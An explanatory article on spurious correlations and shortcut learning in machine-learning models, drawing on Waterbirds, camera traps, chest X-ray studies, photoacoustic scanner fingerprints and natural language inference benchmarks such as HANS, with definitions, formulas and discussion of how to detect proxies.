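# Spurious correlations in learned models: when a proxy stops matching the truth

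## What is a spurious correlation in a learned model?

A model that learns from examples will use any feature of the input that helps it match the labels, even if the feature is unrelated to what its builders wanted it to learn. A spurious correlation is an association between such a feature and the right answer that holds in the training data but does not hold in other data the model will be used on. Researchers have found such correlations in photographs, medical scans and text, but the vocabulary is easiest to learn from Waterbirds, a small artificial set of bird pictures.

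### The Waterbirds dataset

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset to study how much an image classifier relies on the background instead of the object. They cut birds out of photographs from an existing collection and pasted each one onto a water background (ocean or lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds such as gulls and puffins, and waterfowl such as mallards) from landbirds (all other species). In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, and gave the remaining 5% of each the opposite background. This gives 4,795 training images in four groups of very unequal size, which LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*,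 count as follows.

| Bird | Background | Training images | Share of training set | Answer from the background alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | 3,498 | 73.0% | Right |
| Landbird | Water | 184 | 3.8% | Wrong |
| Waterbird | Land | 56 | 1.2% | Wrong |
| Waterbird | Water | 1,057 | 22.0% | Right |

(Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), print the same four sizes against a different order of groups, which makes waterbirds on water the largest. Sagawa and colleagues state that the smallest group is the 56 waterbirds on land, so the order in the table is the correct one.)

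A rule that uses only the background, predicting "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land, is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%, and wrong on the other 240. Always predicting "landbird" would be right on only about 77%. A land background is a more reliable predictor than a water background. Of the images with a land background, 98.4% show a landbird, but only 85.2% of those with a water background show a waterbird, because landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one.

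### The basic terms

The *truth* is the property that a model's builders want it to predict or, for a system that acts, the goal they want it to pursue. In Waterbirds, the truth is the kind of bird. A *proxy* is a feature or measurement that agrees with the truth on most or all of the training data but not in general. In Waterbirds, the proxy is the background. A *divergent case* is an input on which the two disagree, such as a gull in a bamboo forest. A *counterexample* is a divergent case in the training data that carries its true label. The Waterbirds training set has 240 divergent cases, and all of them are counterexamples because they are labeled by bird rather than by background.

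*Ordinary training*, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation, chooses the model's parameters θ so as to make the average error over the training set as small as possible:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the i-th input, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta(x_i)$ the model's prediction and $\ell$ a penalty for a wrong prediction. The formula does not distinguish the bird from the background. It also gives every image the same weight, so the 56 waterbirds on land together make up 1.2% of the weight in the average.

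A *group* is the set of examples that share the same true label and proxy value, so each row of the table is a group. *Worst-group accuracy* is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. The background rule has a worst-group accuracy of zero, even though its average accuracy is 95%.

A *distribution shift* is a change between the data that trained a model and the data on which people use it. Waterbirds includes one by design. In its test set of 5,794 images, half of the waterbirds and half of the landbirds appear on each background, so the background rule's accuracy drops from 95% to 50%. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds partly because the rare groups in the test set would have been too small to measure with the training proportions. When they report average test accuracy, however, they weight the four groups by their shares of the training set. The background rule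 would still score 95% on that average, so a model can have a high average on Waterbirds without ever using the bird.

Even this tidy dataset contains errors. *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) found that some landbirds were labeled "waterbird" because of similar species names, and that some of the background photographs already had birds in them. These errors affect the results substantially. Worst-group accuracy after ordinary training was 60% in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, but about 81% when Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues used the corrected images.

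### The definition in symbols

*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) has a compact definition. Split the input into core features *c*, such as the shape and plumage of the bird, and a remaining part *a*, the proxy. With *y* for the true label, *a* is a spurious feature if

$$P_{\text{train}}(c \mid y) = P_{\text{use}}(c \mid y) \quad\text{but}\quad P_{\text{train}}(a \mid y) \neq P_{\text{use}}(a \mid y)$$

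In the Waterbirds dataset, a gull looks the same in the training and test sets, but the share of waterbirds with water behind them falls from 95% to 50%.

Bayes' theorem shows how the proxy gets into a prediction. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, factor the probability of a label into a part due to the core features, a part due to the proxy and the base rate of the label. Leaving out the core features for simplicity, this gives

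$$P(y \mid a) = P(y) \times \frac{P(a \mid y)}{P(a)}$$

In the training set, 23.2% of the images show waterbirds. Of the waterbird images, 95.0% have water backgrounds, compared with only 25.9% of all images. The ratio is 3.67, so a water background raises the probability of a waterbird from 23.2% to 85.2%. In the test set, half of the waterbird images and half of the other images have water backgrounds, so the ratio is 1 and the background is no evidence of whether the bird is a waterbird. A model that has learned the factor of 3.67 still applies it to the test images.

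Yang and colleagues also condition the ratio on the core features. Taken strictly, this means that when the bird's appearance fully determines its kind, the label adds no information, so the ratio is 1 even in training and the formula no longer captures the correlation. The ratio matters for a model that identifies the bird imperfectly, as any model does early in training.

Another definition has the advantage of not needing later data. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, calls a label *y* and an attribute *a* a spurious pair whenever $P_{\text{train}}(y \mid a) \neq P_{\text{train}}(y)$, that is, whenever the attribute changes the probability of the label in the training set. But this is too broad, because it would count webbed feet as just as spurious as a lake, since both raise the probability of a waterbird. The criterion works better for listing candidate attributes, and the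 paper's method then tests which of them the trained model uses.

Researchers also disagree about whether a perfect correlation can be spurious. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, define a spurious attribute as one that occurs with more than one label. Under that definition, deleting the 240 Waterbirds images in which bird and background don't match would remove the spurious correlation, even though nothing in the remaining 4,555 would show whether the label depends on the bird or the background. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, seem clearly right to object that the strength of a correlation should not decide whether it is spurious, and that even a perfect one can be.

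### What researchers mean by "spurious"

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, meaning that it arose by chance or that a third factor causes both variables. Some machine-learning papers use this definition, but most do not. *Probing the Probes* (2025), a study of how to find concepts in the internal activations of networks, does use it, counting a feature as spurious if it predicts the concept without being causally necessary for it. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and recorded each paper's objections to the correlations it discussed. A paper could fall into several categories, and categorizing the papers took a good deal of judgement, so the percentages are rough.

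| Objection to the correlation | Papers | Share of 287 |
|---|---|---|
| It does not hold on other data | 126 | 44% |
| It is irrelevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| It does harm | 80 | 28% |
| A person would not use it | 53 | 18% |
| It is not causal | 12 | 4% |

These objections do not always apply to the same correlations. Bell and Wang give the example of the moon, whose phase affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. Brightness therefore correlates with tidal range, although neither causes the other. The correlation is spurious by the causal definition, but it is also stable, and a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do fairly well. Someone who cares only whether a correlation holds on new data has no reason to object to it.

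Waterbirds is also a mixed case. The background does not make a bird a waterbird, and the association breaks in the test set. But people also use context to recognise objects, as Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues point out, and relying on the background does not obviously harm anyone. Which feature is relevant depends on the task. Steinmann and colleagues note that someone sorting the pictures by habitat would need the background and find the bird distracting.

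Stability is the most workable of these senses because researchers can check it by comparing two sets of frequencies. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also use this sense in *The Clever Hans Mirage*, where features count as spurious because their link to the label tends to change when the data shift. The weakness of this sense, as Bell and Wang argue, is that no correlation holds on all conceivable data. Calling one unstable therefore means little until researchers specify the other data, which they rarely do. Sagawa and colleagues could specify the other data because they made the pictures themselves.

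Worst-group accuracy partly avoids this difficulty. Suppose the later data contain the same four groups as the training set, with the same kinds of image in each, but in unknown proportions. Average accuracy on those data is then a weighted average of the four group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them. Sagawa and colleagues use the same fact in terms of error, where the worst case over all possible mixtures of groups is the error on the worst group. The measure is therefore informative even when the test set has the same group proportions as the training set, as is usual. Of the four standard benchmarks that LaBonte and colleagues examine, only Waterbirds has different proportions in its test set. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where the task is to recognise blond hair and the proxy is gender, blond men make up about 0.9% of both the training and the test images.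 The measure cannot cover a combination of label and proxy that is missing from the test set.

### Where the correlations come from, and their other names

Steinmann and colleagues separate spurious correlations by origin. Some exist in the world. Waterbirds, for example, spend more time on water than landbirds do. Others come from data collection. If every picture of a waterbird came from a photographer who signs his work, and no picture of a landbird did, the signature would predict the label perfectly even though it has nothing to do with birds. More representative sampling would remove the correlation with the signature but not the one with water.

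The same survey reserves "spurious correlation" for a pattern in the data and "shortcut" for a model's reliance on that pattern. The distinction matters because a dataset can contain many spurious correlations that a model trained on it never uses. *Shortcut learning* is the process by which models come to depend on spurious correlations. "Clever Hans" behaviour means much the same thing. Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic at exhibitions in Germany in the early twentieth century, tapping out the answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to involuntary cues in the questioner's posture and face. Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner, and 2 of 35 when he could not.

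*Simplicity bias* is related to these terms but is not a synonym. It is the tendency of neural networks to favour simple patterns, such as a background, over intricate ones, such as an animal's shape, even when both predict the label equally well. This tendency may cause shortcuts. "Confounder" is more confusing because some machine-learning papers use it for the proxy itself. In causal analysis, it means a common cause, such as the moon's phase, which affects both tides and moonlight. Steinmann and colleagues recommend using the word only in this causal sense.

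### Three situations

The 240 divergent images in Waterbirds are labeled by the bird, but the same pictures could make two other training sets. One would drop the 240 and keep the 4,555 images on which bird and background agree, which LaBonte and colleagues would call a complete correlation. The other would keep all 4,795 images and label them by the background, so that the gull in the forest is labeled a landbird and a sparrow over a lake is labeled a waterbird. These background labels are *proxy labels*, which record the value of the proxy whether or not it equals the truth. In any training set with a proxy, the cases where proxy and truth disagree may carry the true label, be missing, or carry only the proxy's label.

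## What proxies have image and medical models relied on?

Sagawa and colleagues put the proxy into Waterbirds on purpose. Proxies in ordinary datasets are accidental, and researchers usually discover them only after a model has learned to use them. The best-known cases in photographs are fairly old. Medical imaging has produced more cases, probably because every hospital has its own machines, markings and mix of patients.

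### Photographs

Camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild, produce a natural version of the Waterbirds problem. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes, and each place has its own mix of species. A classifier can therefore identify some animals by recognising the place. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, collected 57,868 images from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a network on images from ten locations, then tested it on images from other days at those locations and from nine new locations. It misclassified 19.1% of the animal images at the familiar locations and 41.0% at the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so harder species probably do not explain the difference.

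To see how much the background mattered, Beery and colleagues repeated the experiment with images cropped to a box around the animal. The errors fell to 8.1% and 19.6%, which cut the gap from 22 percentage points to 11. However, a crop still contains some background, as well as the lighting and the camera's angle of view. It also makes the animal larger in the network's fixed-size input, which would help at any location. So the experiment clearly shows that the network did badly in new places, but it is weaker evidence that the background was the reason.

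Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, identified a proxy much more precisely. They studied classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of its horse pictures had a source tag in a corner, and such tags were distinctive of horse pictures. To find out which pixels mattered, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a classifier's output score $f(x)$ among the pixels of the image so that the shares $R_p$ add up to the score:

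$$\sum_{p} R_p = f(x)$$

For an older kind of classifier, based on Fisher vectors, much of the score for "horse" came from the corner with the tag. Cutting out the tag considerably weakened the classifier's decision, and pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". A deep network trained on the same pictures hardly reacted when the tag was removed, but it relied on a different proxy for aeroplanes. The network needed square inputs, so the researchers' software padded the edges of the pictures, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they inspected the maps by eye, and found it only when they grouped the maps by similarity.

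Both studies used models that are now long out of date. The most prominent recent comparison of people and networks is a study in *iScience*, published on September 17, 2026 and led by Biyu He of New York University. Her team distorted images to separate an object's overall shape from its texture and internal detail. *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026) reports that more than 200 networks all did worse than people when only the overall shape was available. *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (Rhein-Zeitung, 2026) gives an example in which networks mistook cats for crossword puzzles.

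This result is better described as a different strategy than as a spurious correlation. A cat's fur is part of the cat, and photographs of cats nearly always show it. He's team showed that the networks need texture by removing it, but did not show that the link between fur and cats fails in the pictures the networks normally process. Nam, Rios and Mel (2026), in *ShapeY*, group texture with background as cues other than shape, which is reasonable for measuring shape recognition. The distinction matters for spurious correlations, because a cow photographed on a beach still has its hide but is no longer surrounded by pasture. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) comes closer to testing cases where texture and object don't match, since it uses 120,000 images of objects with substituted textures, but such objects are rare outside a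 laboratory. Texture would become a spurious feature for a system that had to work in fog or at dusk, when a camera may record only an outline.

### Hospitals and scanners

Medical models can rely on the hospital or machine that produced an image, much as other image models rely on the background. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two sources, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They measured its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third source, Indiana University.

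The first figure is high largely because pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays (34.2%) than in the NIH ones (1.2%). Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia cases but only 20% of the other X-rays. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without using any information about the lungs, gives an AUROC of 0.861. That ranking can't separate X-rays from the same hospital, and the network's AUROC within a single hospital was only 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH.

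A second network, trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, was right on more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each of the two hospitals. One easy clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but the network could identify the hospital without it. In a sample of NIH images, an average of 36 out of 49 regions each indicated the hospital with at least 95% probability.

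The pneumonia network could therefore have used the hospital as a proxy for pneumonia. To test whether networks do this, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital and with 5% pneumonia overall, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. The third column of the table is calculated from the pneumonia rates, and the last two are their measurements.

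| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC expected from the hospital alone | AUROC on the same two hospitals | AUROC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on the hospitals it was trained on, but it did not improve at Indiana. The apparent decline at Indiana is uncertain because there were only 39 cases of pneumonia there, and the 95% confidence interval for the lowest figure (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps with the one for the balanced set (0.645 to 0.819). There is much stronger evidence for the gap in performance between the training hospitals and Indiana, which vanished when the two training hospitals had equal rates of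 pneumonia.

The training data in that study contained counterexamples, since Mount Sinai had many patients without pneumonia and NIH had some with it. Several early datasets for detecting COVID-19 had no counterexamples, because their builders took all the positive X-rays from one collection and all the negative ones from another. Any consistent difference between the collections therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee recreated such a dataset in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), using 408 positive images, mostly cropped from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative images from NIH. Networks trained on it performed very well on held-out images from the same collections, but lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia in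 Spain.

DeGrave and colleagues checked several other explanations for the gap. It appeared in simpler models too, and it persisted when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so it was not due to infected patients with normal-looking lungs. Networks trained on the Valencia images also did much worse on the other dataset, even though the Valencia positives and negatives came from the same region. The positives came from more hospitals than the negatives and from a different period, which apparently left enough of a difference between the images for the networks to learn.

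Attribution maps, which show how much each part of an image contributes to the output, sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the edges of the image and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. DeGrave and colleagues therefore swapped these letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. The swap raised the predicted log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85 in the negative X-ray, multiplying the odds by about a million. It lowered them by 5.63 in the positive one, dividing the odds by about 280. Very few of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect. The exact sizes apply only to that pair of images, but the results leave little doubt that the networks used the letters.

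Scanners also leave traces in their images, even when they are the same model. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, studied calf images of 295 people from two scanners. Photoacoustic imaging sends pulses of laser light into tissue and records the resulting sound waves. About half of the people had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs. After the team had corrected the known artefacts, a network could still identify the scanner with an AUROC of 1.0, and a patch of tissue 3 mm square was enough for an AUROC of 0.98. The disease was much harder to detect, with an AUROC of about 0.77.

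The team then selected training sets in which scanner and disease were correlated to different degrees, measured by the phi coefficient φ. If half the people are ill and each scanner was used for half of the people, φ = 0.5 means that three quarters of the ill people but a quarter of the healthy ones were on the first scanner. A network trained with a correlation of this size did well on test sets with the same correlation or a stronger one, but did steadily worse as the correlation in the test set weakened and then reversed. A network trained without the correlation performed about equally well on all the test sets.

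Bias between the scanners was already apparent at a correlation of 0.25. In the same balanced case, that means the scanner agrees with the diagnosis for only 62.5% of people. So even a fairly poor predictor can distort a model if it is much easier to detect than the truth. However, the two scanners were different versions of the same scanner model, so part of the difference between them may come from the version. Knopp, Bender and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*, had found that a patient's sex can also act as a shortcut in photoacoustic imaging, though in the 2026 data the scanner left a stronger trace than sex did.

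### Signs that a doctor has already acted

Some proxies come from medical care itself. Doctors commonly treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network trained on the NIH X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. He then checked every collapsed lung in the test set for a drain, and 80% had one. The network's AUROC was 0.87 for collapsed lungs overall, 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without. It therefore did worse on the untreated cases, which can be fatal and for which a diagnosis would be most useful.

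The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 does not by itself prove that the network relied on drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected the labels to be more accurate for images with drains, and lungs bad enough to need a drain might also be easier to recognise. The dataset's builders extracted the labels from radiology reports, and *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that some images taken after treatment have positive labels. The network may therefore sometimes have been marked correct for detecting a drain next to a lung that was no longer collapsed.

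Later work gives much stronger evidence that networks use chest drains as a proxy for a collapsed lung. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that networks were more confident of a collapsed lung whenever a drain was present, even in patients whose lungs had not collapsed, so the severity of the collapse cannot explain the effect. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reported that performance fell on two large X-ray collections when researchers left out the images with drains.

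One skin-image model learned to associate the marks that clinicians draw on the skin with malignant lesions, and it produced 40% more false positives when such marks were present, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, from August 2026. Rulers are another such proxy, because cancer clinics often photograph a growth beside one to track its size.

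*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) describes G-AUDIT, a method from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration for finding such proxies before anyone trains a model. It extends the earlier *Data AUDIT* (2023). For each recorded attribute of the images, G-AUDIT estimates *detectability*, which is how well a model can recover the attribute from the image alone, and *utility*, which is how much the attribute helps predict the label. A medically irrelevant attribute that scores high on both is a likely shortcut. In the image dataset the team audited, the riskiest attributes were the image's height and width and the year of collection. Doctors would be unlikely to check these, but they may well indicate which clinic or camera an image came from.

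The same two quantities help explain the photoacoustic results. The scanner was detectable in every version of the training data, but it had utility only when it was correlated with the disease. An audit of this kind shows what a model could exploit, but not whether a particular model does. It also misses attributes that nobody has recorded or thought to measure. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* partly addresses this with networks that each detect one property of the image itself. Sharpness and contrast separated positive from negative cases in COVIDx, an early public COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

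### Why a held-out test set from the same source hides the fault

Developers normally set aside a random part of their data for testing. This exposes a model that has memorised its training examples, because memorised answers are no help with new ones. It does not expose a model that relies on a proxy, because the proxy works on the new examples as well. If *d* is the share of divergent cases in the test set, then

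$$\text{accuracy} = (1-d)\,A_{\text{agree}} + d\,A_{\text{diverge}}$$

where $A_{\text{agree}}$ is the model's accuracy on the cases where proxy and truth agree and $A_{\text{diverge}}$ its accuracy on the others. A random split gives the test set roughly the same *d* as the training set, so the background rule would keep its 95% on a random split of the Waterbirds training images. A larger test set would only measure that figure more precisely. Nor does it help to keep each patient's images on one side of the split, as Zech and colleagues did for the NIH patients, because new patients at the same hospital get the same metal tokens.

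The problem also affects how developers choose between models. Someone who saw only the results from the two training hospitals in the table above would prefer the network that scored 0.899 to the one that scored 0.739, although the second did better at Indiana. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, had a related difficulty when they compared methods for removing proxies. Their validation data contained too few examples from the rare groups for them to choose the methods' settings reliably.

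A test set from the same source can sometimes reveal a proxy. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the problem with chest drains in an ordinary test set because a fifth of its collapsed lungs had no drain, and they could measure those cases separately. But in the COVID-19 dataset with one source for each diagnosis, *d* is zero for the source of the image, so the term $A_{\text{diverge}}$ drops out. No way of dividing up the test scores could then distinguish a network that recognised the disease from one that recognised the collection.

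### What each kind of test can prove

Testing a system at another hospital comes closest to showing what a buyer wants to know, but a drop in performance does not reveal its cause, since hospitals differ in more than their proxies. Mount Sinai, for instance, had sicker patients than Indiana, and its X-rays were labelled positive even when the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. A good result can also mislead, because some proxies also work at the new hospital. A network that looks for chest drains could pass at any hospital that uses them. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. If either is correlated with COVID-19 in both places, a network can use it and still pass. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease,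 since part of the performance that remained at new hospitals was probably also due to proxies.

Splitting the results by subgroup can catch a proxy that works everywhere, and it shows which patients the model fails. Its main weakness is that someone must first suspect the proxy and label it. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) makes this point about differences in the image signal that do not appear in clinical records. Automatic clustering sometimes helps. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the collapsed-lung cases by the network's internal features, 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had drains, against 84% in the low-error cluster. The same method did not find the relevant subgroups in a set of bone and joint X-rays. Even with the right subgroups, a performance gap may only mean that some cases are harder,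 so it helps to check whether the proxy also raises the model's score in healthy patients.

Attribution maps can reveal a proxy that nobody suspected, which is how the tag on the horse pictures was found. They show where a model finds its evidence but not what the evidence is. A bright spot in an empty corner of an X-ray is a clear warning, but one on the lung is much less reassuring than it seems, because models could identify the hospital from most regions of the NIH images. In the photoacoustic images, even a tiny patch of tissue was enough to identify the scanner. A network could therefore be using a proxy found within the right organ. Sharpness and contrast are even harder to see on a map because they affect the whole image.

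Editing the image gives the most direct evidence of what a trained model uses. If removing or adding one feature changes the output, and equally large random edits do not, then the model uses that feature, at least in that image. The method works well for tags and letters, but it is much less useful for a proxy that is spread through the image. In the photoacoustic study, for example, corrections failed to remove the scanner's traces. A negative result also rules out only the feature that the researchers edited, and the deep network that ignored the source tag on horses still used the padding around aeroplanes.

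When a proxy can't be cut out of an image, the best evidence comes from training new networks on datasets that differ only in the correlation, as Zech and colleagues and Bender and colleagues did. This shows that the correlation in the training data causes the reliance, wherever the proxy is in the image. But the method requires enough data to discard some, and it shows only how a training procedure behaves, so a hospital would still have to test any network it already uses.

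## What proxies have language and vision-language models relied on?

Most of the known proxies in text are habits of wording. Researchers have studied them most in natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences, the *premise* and the *hypothesis*, and decides whether the second follows from the first. The usual labels are *entailment* (the hypothesis must be true if the premise is), *contradiction* (it must be false), and *neutral* (neither). The label depends on both sentences, so a model that sees only one should do little better than guess.

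### Hiding the first sentence

Two large datasets dominated early work on the task. For SNLI, which has about 570,000 pairs, crowd workers read the caption of a photograph and wrote one hypothesis for each label. MultiNLI was collected in much the same way, with premises from sources such as fiction, letters and telephone calls. Two teams then trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) used fastText, a simple program that uses only which words and word pairs occur. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) used a neural network called InferSent. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) later repeated the test with ELECTRA-Small, a small pretrained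 language model.

| Dataset and hypothesis-only model | Always guessing the most common label | Hypothesis only | Both sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, fastText (2018) | 34.3% | 67.0% | 86.5% |
| SNLI, InferSent (2018) | 34.3% | 69.0% | 89.3% |
| MultiNLI, fastText (2018) | 35.4% | 53.9% | 77.0% |
| SNLI, ELECTRA-Small (2025) | 33.3% | 61.6% | 89.4% |

In the 2018 rows, the figures for both sentences come from stronger models with different designs. The 2025 row is a cleaner comparison because the same kind of model produced both figures. Poliak and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets. Their hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, and it beat the best published result on one.

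These cues come from how workers wrote sentences to fit an assigned label. The easiest way to contradict a caption is to negate it, and Román Jaimes found that the words "nobody is" occur in 1,784 SNLI hypotheses, all of them contradictions. Workers who needed an entailed sentence often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For a neutral sentence, they often added a purpose that the picture could not confirm. The instructions may have encouraged this. Gururangan and colleagues point out that the sample answers for a picture of two dogs in a field included animals "outdoors" and puppies running "to catch a stick". Even hypotheses containing "a cat" are contradictions 85% of the time, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs.

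Some of these cues have more counterexamples than others. SNLI contains some hypotheses with "a cat" that are not contradictions, but none with "nobody is", so nothing in the dataset separates that phrase from the contradiction label. Deleting the easy pairs may not help. Gururangan and colleagues note that removing every contradiction containing "no" would make the word a sign that a pair is *not* a contradiction.

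### Whether the models use the giveaways

A score of 61.6% without the premise shows that the dataset has a flaw, but not that a model trained on both sentences ignores the premise. Román Jaimes argues that any accuracy between 33.3% and 61.6% probably reflects spurious correlations, but a model that compares the two sentences properly would also get the easy pairs right.

Gururangan and colleagues tested the models more directly by dividing the SNLI test set into pairs that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three models that read both premise and hypothesis scored 93.4% on the first set and 72.7% on the second. The drop suggests that the model used cues in the hypothesis, although the second set may also contain pairs that are harder for other reasons. The model must also have used the premise, because a model that used only the classifier's cues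 would have scored zero on the second set.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested directly whether models ignore the premise. They edited the premises of 300 SNLI pairs so that the correct label changed, and left the hypotheses alone. They used 50 pairs for each possible change of label, all of which a simple cue-based classifier had labelled correctly before the edit. In one pair, the hypothesis has a girl riding her ox in a desert, and moving her from a green field to the Sahara in the premise changed the label from contradiction to entailment. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would keep giving the old label.

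RoBERTa, a pretrained language model from 2019, gave the new label for 76% to 90% of the pairs in five of the six kinds of change. In the sixth, from neutral to entailment, the figure was only 42%. The average was 73%, compared with 16% for a word-counting model that saw both sentences. RoBERTa clearly used the premise, but the paper's title goes a little too far, because the model was wrong on about a quarter of the edited pairs after scoring 91% on the ordinary test set. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), which covered more tasks and datasets, found that some full models still rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data.

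ELECTRA-Small, the small model in Román Jaimes's replication, seems to be one of these mixed cases. A language model rewrote each premise to change the correct label but kept the hypothesis, whose wording hinted at the original label. After ordinary training, ELECTRA-Small labelled both the original and the rewritten pair correctly 63.5% of the time. If it had independently been right 89.4% of the time on each, it would have got both right about 80% of the time.

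### The HANS challenge set

Hiding the premise cannot reveal a cue that depends on both sentences. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models were relying on word overlap, predicting entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise. Of the MultiNLI training pairs with complete overlap, 2,158 are entailments and 261 are not, so the rule is right on 89% of them. The 261 counterexamples make up less than 0.1% of the 392,702 training pairs. In about half of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as when "I don't care" precedes "I care", and a model could handle those by learning a separate rule about negation.

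To test for the overlap rule, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from 30 templates. In every pair the words of the hypothesis all come from the premise. In half of the pairs the hypothesis follows, as with "The banker near the judge saw the actor" and "The banker saw the actor". In the other half it does not:

- Premise: "The doctor saw the lawyer."
- Hypothesis: "The lawyer saw the doctor."

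The templates also cover two narrower rules. One treats any unbroken run of words from the premise as entailed, and the other does the same for any complete grammatical unit, such as the clause after "if". McCoy and colleagues chose nouns that could plausibly do or undergo each action, so that a model could not pass by spotting absurd sentences. They also used only verbs that appear in MultiNLI at least 50 times in each construction the templates need.

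Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, then one of the strongest language models, labelled nearly every HANS pair an entailment. On the pairs where the rules fail, accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for random guessing. BERT scored 84% on the MultiNLI test set but 0% on pairs like the one about the doctor and the lawyer. It did better on some other templates, scoring 49% on clauses after "if" and similar words.

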